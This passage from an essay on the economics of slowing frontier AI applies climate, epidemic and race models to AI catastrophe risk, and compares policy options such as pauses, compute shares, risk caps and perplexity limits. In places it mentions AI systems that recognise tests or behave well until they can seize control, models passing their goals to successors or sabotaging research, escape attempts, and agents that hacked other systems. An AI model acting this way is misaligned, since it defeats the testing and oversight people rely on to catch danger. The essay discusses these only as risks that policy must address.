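The planner accepts this because people survive the crossing of the threshold, though with a worse climate and stricter policy. If crossing it meant human extinction, c₁ would be zero, since more carbon could do no further harm to people, but L would be so large that it dominated the sum. We therefore can't use the modest increase in the carbon tax to judge how much a possible AI catastrophe should slow training.

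Several thresholds can matter much more than one, particularly if crossing one makes crossing another more likely. Lemoine and Traeger's *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016) found that a group of uncertain thresholds nearly doubled today's best carbon tax and increased the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by almost 150 percent. But *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) found that the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116. Part of that increase came from different assumptions about how much policymakers dislike uncertainty.

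### More than one catastrophe

Society also faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. In *Averting Catastrophes*, a 2015 paper, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that it can be a mistake to avert all of several catastrophes, even if each would be worth averting on its own.

Suppose people would permanently give up a share w of their consumption to avert a particular catastrophe, and that averting it would actually take a share τ. With a relative risk aversion of η, which must be above 1, define

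B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s, because the benefits of averting them (the Bs) add up while the costs (the Ks) multiply.

In an invented example, two catastrophes each have a w of 20 percent and a τ of 18 percent, and η is 2. Either is worth averting alone, because averting one gives 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025, equivalent to a permanent 2.5 percent rise in consumption. Averting both gives 1.5 × 0.82² = 1.009, a gain of only 0.9 percent, so society should avert just one. After averting one, people expect to be richer in future, so the losses from the other would hurt them less.

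This matters for the very large sacrifices in some models of AI risk, such as giving up 83 percent of consumption to remove a half-percent chance of catastrophe, because people could not make several sacrifices of that size at once. It matters much less for cheap measures. If averting each catastrophe in the example cost 1 percent of consumption, society should avert both.

The basic version of the model treats the catastrophes as independent, but AI could affect the risk from the others. More capable models might help terrorists make a virus or help doctors stop one. An estimate of the value of slowing AI should include both effects.

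### Are the damage functions invented?

In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Pindyck also called the models themselves "close to useless" for policy analysis. One of his main objections was that modellers make up their damage functions, with almost no theory or data about what happens at high temperatures.

In DICE, for example, damage rises with the square of temperature, but actual damage could as easily rise with the cube. If both curves put damage at 3.1 percent at 3°C, the squared curve gives 12.5 percent at 6°C and the cubed curve gives 25 percent. At 1.2°C they give 0.5 and 0.2 percent, a difference that would be hard to detect among everything else that affects an economy.

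Pindyck also objected to modellers' freedom to choose a discount rate. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today at 1 percent a year and less than $8 at 5 percent. He argued that precise-looking results built on such choices give a false impression of knowledge, and he preferred simpler calculations based on expert opinion about catastrophic outcomes.

Modellers replied in a 2017 exchange. John Weyant argued that the models are useful mainly for insight, because they show how different assumptions lead to different policies. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended using the models in US regulation, where agencies need some figure for the harm from carbon, and called for better research to support them. Economists have since drawn on more data about farming, health and other sectors. Bauer et al. cite one resulting central estimate of $185 a tonne, which is far above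 the figures from the older versions of DICE.

The criticism is still a serious one, because when Ye and colleagues varied five inputs to their model, the damage function had the most influence on the results overall. The modellers' reply justifies using such a model to find out which assumptions matter, but not treating the model's best policy as the right one. The reply is even weaker for AI catastrophe, because nobody has the data to estimate even the lower part of the damage curve.

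### From carbon to AI capability

The table shows the closest equivalents in AI to the main parts of a climate model.

| Part of the model | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock that causes harm | Carbon in the air | Capability of existing models |
| Damage function | Output lost at each temperature | Hazard at each level of capability |
| Signal | Temperature and observed damage | Tests, incidents and monitoring |
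| Control | Carbon tax, cleaner equipment | Pace of training, safety research, limits on use |
| Time available | Decades or centuries | Possibly months or years |
| Reversibility | Slow before a threshold, partial after it | Often quick before loss of control, none after it |

Like carbon, capability builds up, and it is hard to remove once knowledge of how to build a model has spread. But tonnes of carbon can be added together because each has the same effect whoever emits it, whereas two weak models don't add up to a strong one. Compute is easier to count than capability, but better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute produces. A model of AI risk would also need to include a state hazard, because existing systems can remain dangerous after training stops. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, by contrast, there is no risk of crossing the threshold once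 warming stops.

The damage function is easy to replace in principle. The modeller multiplies each year's well-being by the chance that humanity has survived until then, as Jones's models do, instead of subtracting a share of output. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year then has the same effect as raising the discount rate by one percentage point, except that people can lower the hazard by going slowly or doing safety research. Estimating the hazard is the difficult part.

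The evidence about AI is also less reliable. In the climate models, a high climate sensitivity produces different temperatures from a low one every year, so each year's temperature helps people estimate the sensitivity. Kelly and Tan's finding that people can quickly rule out the worst cases doesn't apply to an AI system that recognises tests or behaves well until it can take control, because such a system can look the same as a safe one.

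The method may apply to the speed of AI progress, which researchers can measure better than the level of capability. Over a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold if they doubled every 3.6 months but only 3.3-fold if they doubled every 7 months, so a year of measurements could distinguish the two rates.

Governments can control carbon with a tax or quotas. Karp and Zhang found that taxes were slightly better for greenhouse gases, and explained when quotas would be better. A regulator who sets a tax doesn't know exactly how much firms will emit in response, and this uncertainty is more harmful the more steeply damage rises with emissions. If the hazard from AI rises as steeply as in Gan's scenario, the same reasoning favours a direct limit over a tax.

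Climate policymakers also have much more time to learn. Kelly and Tan's planner rules out the worst cases in about 17 years, while temperatures on Lemoine and Traeger's best path without a threshold don't peak until 2187. The planner therefore learns the most important fact in about a tenth of the time available. To do the same in Gan's 18-month scenario, researchers would have to rule out the worst cases in less than two months.

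AI can be easier to reverse than climate change before a catastrophe, but not after one. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, by contrast, the planner can still respond afterwards by cutting emissions sharply. A warning just before the threshold would therefore be more valuable for AI than for climate policy, if somebody acted on it.

### Existing models of AI and the economy

Modellers have begun to build integrated assessment models that include AI, but the two best-developed ones leave out AI catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI published GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. In GATE, society invests part of its output in chips and in research on hardware and software. These investments increase the effective computing power available for AI, which determines how many tasks AI can automate. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for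 more computing power. Users can change the assumptions and see how quickly the economy would grow. Because the model contains no hazard, they can use it to estimate what society would gain from faster AI but not how much danger would justify slowing down.

Ye and colleagues' model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE. In the model, AI raises productivity, automates work, uses energy, makes the rest of the economy somewhat cleaner, and helps people adapt to warming. In one scenario, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1 percent a year instead of slowing to 1.8 percent by 2100. In the other, AI is like a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent.

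With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the slower scenario and 0.8°C in the faster one. The extra climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the slower scenario and a quarter in the faster one. With the best carbon tax, they cancel less than 4 percent in either scenario.

Stricter climate policy also makes more AI investment worthwhile. In the faster scenario, the best rate of AI investment in 2100 is 5.1 percent of output under weak climate policy but 12.7 percent under a 2°C limit, because warming takes away less of the future gain. A safety measure that lowered the chance of catastrophe could raise the value of AI investment in the same way. But the climate policies in the model restrict emissions, not AI, so this result doesn't show that the gains from limiting training would make up for the losses.

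The model's equations don't include any chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe. In the faster scenario, AI adds 2.3 percentage points to growth. By the rule in Jones's first model, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, an extinction hazard of about 0.4 percent a year would cancel that benefit. In the slower scenario, a hazard of 0.05 percent a year would be enough. These rough figures suggest that including this hazard could change the best level of investment far more than AI's energy use does.

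### What epidemics add

Economists had to model a much faster hazard in 2020. The standard model of an epidemic divides people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who are infected (I) and those who have recovered or died. In a population of N, the number of infections changes each day by

βSI/N − γI,

where β measures how easily the disease spreads and γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. Economists added a lockdown, which reduces β but also reduces output, and looked for the policy with the lowest total cost in lives and lost income. In *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, from April 2020, Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Francesco Lippi found that the best lockdown would cover 60 percent of people after a month and shrink to 20 percent after three months.

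Researchers could estimate the inputs within weeks because thousands of people were catching Covid, and governments could revise their policies as the estimates changed. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled a rule for Britain under which restrictions would begin when hospitals admitted 100 Covid patients to intensive care in a week and end when weekly admissions fell below 50. They estimated that restrictions would be in force about two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

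Even evidence that arrives quickly can come late when a hazard grows fast. If infections double every four days and deaths occur about 20 days after infection, infections will have grown 32-fold by the time a government can use deaths to estimate how many people were infected 20 days earlier. A government that waited for deaths to rise would act much too late to prevent the first wave, but it could still bring infections down and would know more before the second wave.

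A rule of this kind could work for AI harms that are frequent and survivable, such as cyberattacks by AI agents. Regulators could count the attacks, tighten access to models when the number rose, and loosen it when the number fell. Loss of control can't be counted this way, so a trigger for it would have to depend on test results, capability, or escape attempts that people had stopped.

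## What does competition do to the case for waiting?

A company that waits for better evidence may lose the gain to a rival. In the earlier worked example, scaling a system at once was worth 30 to the developer, and waiting for a test that catches half of all dangerous systems was worth 54. Now suppose that a rival may scale a similar, untested system during the wait and take the whole gain. If the developer then got nothing, waiting would still be better as long as the chance of the rival doing this was below 44 percent.

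The rival's system is as likely to be dangerous as the developer's, and a catastrophe would hurt them both. A developer who waits and loses the race gets no gain and still faces a 10 percent chance of losing 600. Waiting is then better only if the chance of losing the race is below 21 percent. If the rival is certain to go ahead, waiting is worth −60 and scaling first is worth 30. The difference of 90 is the expected gain from winning, which does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the loss were 1,200, the developer would expect to lose 30 by scaling and 120 by waiting, and so would still scale.

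### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

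Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e.

With an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 40 percent. The leader can take every precaution only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

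More information can make this race more dangerous. If the enmity is 1 and capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's have a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know both capabilities, the chance is 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that information can increase or reduce the danger. Rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who discover that they are close may take fewer precautions.

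Companies have cut corners under competitive pressure. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies real options theory to two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner pays I to deploy a system worth V, which is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

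leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position a state prefers. Each state would rather lead whenever V is above I/π.

In an invented example, V is 100, π is 80 percent, D is 500 and I is 10. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 100, so each state hurries to deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. A state without a rival would deploy only if V were above 137.5, and a planner who counted the harm to both states would require V to be above 262.5. A state in the race would deploy if V were above 12.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 137.5 the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end of this range to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower end.

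A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys can make waiting valuable again. Tan shows that a penalty of 2D for deploying an unsafe system, or 1,000 in the example, raises the threshold in the race to the planner's 262.5. No state could pay that much after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that states deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Because the forfeit would be certain, a deposit of 200 would be enough, but that is still twice the value of the system, and it is hard to see who would collect it from a major power. The states could instead agree to share the prize, but the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it.

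Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys at once. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason for restraint. If both states in the AI race could hold back, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found this in a 2025 model, in which cooperation is stable once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way.

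### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the takeoff scenario in which full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

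A company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by enough. Under a common rule that binds all three and maximises their joint profits, the month has to save only 0.25 percentage points of hazard, which makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company requires

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × b = 0.75 + 7.5,

or about 8.3 points. Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and b is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times the common rule's 0.25 because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The second term is the contest for the prize.

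The table shows what happens without one or both of these forces, using Gan's results and formulas.

| | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
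| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. But if the companies already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average, so the uncounted hazard accounts for the larger share.

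Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability and finish in 18 months, then set the strength of competition to produce that behaviour, so these results are not evidence that competition causes the present speed of AI development. If competition were half as strong, the companies would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no strength of competition would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

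The 69 months also depend on the common rule leaving out the benefits to customers and the harm to the public. Companies in the model lose little by waiting, and using 0.06 percent of compute for capability is close to a pause. A government that valued earlier medicines might choose a much faster pace.

### One company's restraint and open publication

If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for capability from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every company. Most of this reduction depends on the assumption that each company produces a third of the danger. Even if the rivals had not slowed, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent. If most of the danger came from whichever company was ahead, restraint by a company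 that was behind would achieve much less.

When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps without winning it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount.

Publishing research could remove the incentive to race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all three. In the model, each would then bear the full hazard of its own work, and they would slow to the common rule's pace. In practice, companies would probably share much less than this, since they could delay publishing or keep their best work private. Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the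 findings too. Publication might also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger the model leaves out.

### When does mutual restraint last?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each can permanently stop development, and the danger comes only from further development.

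If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where going further alone would no longer be worth the risk. One firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too. If firms are too slow to detect that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They also race if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Faster detection can even make an agreement harder at first, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

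Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. What happens depends on the average hazard of a race:

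- Below (1 − g)(α − β), level firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader would sometimes slow down even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, a leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together. In an illustrative example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing, measured against its initial rate of profit. If it slows down, it gets 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after drawing level or, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival then joins it in pacing. The leader in this example would therefore gain from slowing down even if it were unsure of its rival, as long as it saw more than about a 17 percent chance that the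 rival would join in. If safety research is too far behind, though, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing less stable because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, when the hazard also has a low enough ceiling, firms can keep pacing only if they see each other's new models after a short delay. Outside evaluators who report on companies' internal models could shorten that delay.

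### The argument for staying in front

A careful company that slows down may let a less careful one build the most dangerous system. In Tan's version of this argument, a state that thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent sees an extra benefit of 500 × 0.1 = 50 in deploying first, if D is 500. In the earlier example, it would deploy even if the system were worth nothing. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If every company believes it is the safest, most of them are wrong, and the companies most worried about catastrophe may race the hardest.

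The argument can still be right if the rival really is less careful and is close behind. Suppose slowing down would lower the leader's own risk from 20 to 10 percent, while the rival's system would carry a risk of 40 percent. Slowing down then increases the total risk only if the rival has more than a one in three chance of overtaking. If the rival's risk were 80 percent, that threshold would fall to one in seven. If it were 20 percent, the same as the leader's at full speed, slowing down could not increase the total risk.

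How long a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. A company six months ahead can pause for about six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a rival at full speed catches up. If the leading company is only a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, competition is a good argument against a long pause by that company alone. It is a poor argument against a short pause, because a lead improves safety only if the leader at some point uses it to be more careful. The argument also fails if the rival would slow down too.

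The same argument applies between countries. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so unless China accepted similar limits, how long American companies could safely wait would depend on their lead. Gan's 69-month takeoff is 51 months longer than the race, far more than a lead of a few months could cover.

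### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is expected to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The controls should also prevent AI systems from unintentionally hacking other systems, which OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

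The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and puts no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes it as thin on details. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

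Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. But in Gan's model, if every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by raising capability work from 50 to 75 percent. With the same increase in safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The accord does not require any particular level of safety research, and the model does not include the accord's audits, which might catch dangerous systems that more research would miss.

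The audits could also help companies trust one another enough to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would require rivals to learn quickly when a company's internal models were advancing too fast. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could use those meetings to negotiate a common pace. Gan warns that such an agreement between competitors would raise questions under competition law.

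## Should a rule limit risk, computing power, capability or speed?

Companies or governments that wanted a common pace would have to decide what to limit. They could cap the risk of catastrophe, the compute that companies use for training, the capability of their models, or the speed at which one model follows another. The choice matters because nobody knows how these are related. If everyone knew, a government could pick the amount of compute that produced the level of risk it wanted, and it would hardly matter which of the four it capped.

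In 1974 Weitzman analysed a similar choice, between taxing pollution and ordering firms to clean up a set amount, for a government that wants less pollution but doesn't know how much the cleanup will cost. If the government taxes pollution at $50 a tonne, a factory will clean up until the next tonne would cost more than $50. It might clean up 100 tonnes if cleaning is cheap and 25 if it is expensive. If the government instead orders the factory to clean up 50 tonnes, the last tonne might cost $25 or $100. The government can therefore fix the cost of the last tonne with a tax or the amount of pollution with an order, but the other stays uncertain.

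For AI, the main unknown is safety productivity. Gan points out that a cap on risk fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while a fixed pause or a limit on compute does the reverse. The table shows this for Gan's scenario, in which full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The last column applies Gan's formulas to the case where the company pauses at the start, continues safety research at the usual level, and then resumes its original path.

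| Safety productivity | Delay under a cap on monthly risk | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed in the scenario | 12 months | 40% |
| Half as high | 25 months | 57% |
| A quarter as high | 52 months | 67% |

In general, a rule should fix whichever quantity would be worse to get wrong. That favours capping the risk, since a catastrophe is irreversible and a month of delay usually isn't. But nobody can yet measure the risk, whereas a government can measure computing power by counting chips.

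### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. It recommended starting with the easiest and moving towards those that would work better but take more preparation.

The easiest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, and inspectors would check that none of it went to training. A company could still generate training data early and save it, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The project sees this pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

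A rule could also set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In the project's example, at least 70 percent goes to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside each company would check how the compute was used. A company might try to evade the customer minimum by having an outside firm use the company's models to generate training data and send it back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use.

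Safety research is harder to check because most of it also helps make models more capable. The auditors would make sure that the company published the results and most of the code, rather than judge what each experiment is for. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant to their real models. The project suggests starting with a 5 percent minimum, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability, and raising it to 25 percent once the rules work.

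The government could also restrict which models companies use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Such a rule slows progress most when models are improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research. If the rule exempted safety research and testing, a company could pass off other work as exempt.

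Anthropic announced a much shorter lag in November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and that it wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt from the 14-day wait, and the article objects that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model 14 days behind the frontier has a horizon only about 8 percent shorter than the newest model's, compared with more than 80 percent shorter for a model nine months behind.

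The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on risk, if it can be done well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would limit a weighted average of their estimates, for example to 1 percent a month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. Even so, the project thinks getting the risk down to 1 percent could be extremely difficult.

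Under a risk cap, a company benefits from anything that makes it safer. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, but doing so would not help it meet a compute limit. The cap also slows companies most when their models are most dangerous, whereas a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak.

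A rule that limits risk would depend entirely on assessors' judgment of that risk. Companies would press them to find their models safe, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked. Such bias is harder to prove than a false report about computing power. Assessors who look only a short way ahead might also give companies too little reason to do safety research that takes years.

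### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the risk will stay below some level and that the delay won't let a rival take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows that it can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

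The argument has four steps:

1. The final model has to be under the ceiling. Without any safety research, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times too high. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. This means halving the hazard 5.8 times.
2. Knowledge can grow only so fast. If a company puts all its compute into safety research, S rises by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes.
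3. Getting below the ceiling therefore takes at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If productivity is a fraction a of the assumed value, the research takes at least 17.2/a months, which fits only if a is at least 0.57.

Below 0.57, no rule can satisfy both promises, however it arranges pauses and research. Like the scenario's other numbers, 0.57 is illustrative, not an estimate.

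The minimum productivity rises if either promise is stricter. By the same formula, a ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company would raise it to 0.64. The deadline depends on how far behind the rival is, which is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. With the original ceiling, a 14-month deadline would lower the minimum to 0.54, and a 6-month deadline would raise it to 0.72.

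Gan also finds a policy, called *learn, then replay*, that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The company spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Because compute keeps growing during that year, the company then needs only 12.5 percent of its compute for capability research and uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent if productivity is 0.69 of the assumed value and 2 percent if it equals the assumed value.

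Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has no policy that works and no proof that none exists. The lower figure is optimistic because it leaves out step hazard and is based on all compute going to safety research for the full 30 months, though the company also has to develop its models. If half of what researchers learned from weak models stopped applying to strong ones, the gap would be much wider and "Learn, then replay" would need more than the assumed productivity.

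This safety reduces the services customers get. In the version that works from 0.69, they get nothing until month 30 and so lose all of the first two years' services. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the total value, because the services become far more valuable once the most capable models are in use. If the government could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would also rise from 2 percent to 8 percent.

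The model may underestimate these losses. It assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does, but a company that earned nothing from customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth. With slower growth, it would need a larger share of its compute to repeat its original path, leaving less for safety research.

A monthly ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, it would add up to 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is slightly more than at full speed. The risk under "learn, then replay" is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on the cumulative hazard would cap the total risk directly, but assessors would have to estimate the danger of models that don't exist yet.

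### When slowing down adds risk

If safety research achieves nothing, some of these rules make a catastrophe more likely, because slower progress adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. In Gan's version of the minimum compute shares, for example, capability research gets 7.7 percent of compute and the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent if safety research achieves nothing.

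A lag on research models does more harm in that case. Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that it also causes a year's delay, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 92 percent. The lag slows research most when capability has recently grown fastest, so the company spends much of the extra time with its most dangerous models.

Safety research probably has some effect, so Gan also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how it works. The table shows the range of changes in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

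| Rule | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | Falls by 71 | Falls by 15 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | Falls by 68 | Falls by 21 |
| Cap on monthly risk | Falls by 74 | Rises by 24 |
| Lag on research models | Falls by 36 | Rises by 12 |

The risk cap has both the best and the worst result. It slows a company only when the hazard reaches the cap, by which time existing models are dangerous. The AI Futures Project wants the extra time to come late because capable models could help with safety research. Gan's results support this if stronger models or more compute make safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after the takeoff. Otherwise, rules that move compute into safety research early are more reliable. A government that doesn't know whether either condition holds could require a minimum amount of safety research from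 the start and add a risk cap later.

### Limits on capability

Companies could agree not to build models above a certain level of capability, instead of estimating the risk or counting compute. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and suggested *perplexity* as one of the measures. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had argued for that measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

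*Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, measures how well a model predicts text. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, so a lower number means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. GPT-4 scored 0.91 (40 percent), and a model that scored about 0.76 (47 percent) began producing major new results in mathematics.

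Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only when they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify an initial limit or a date.

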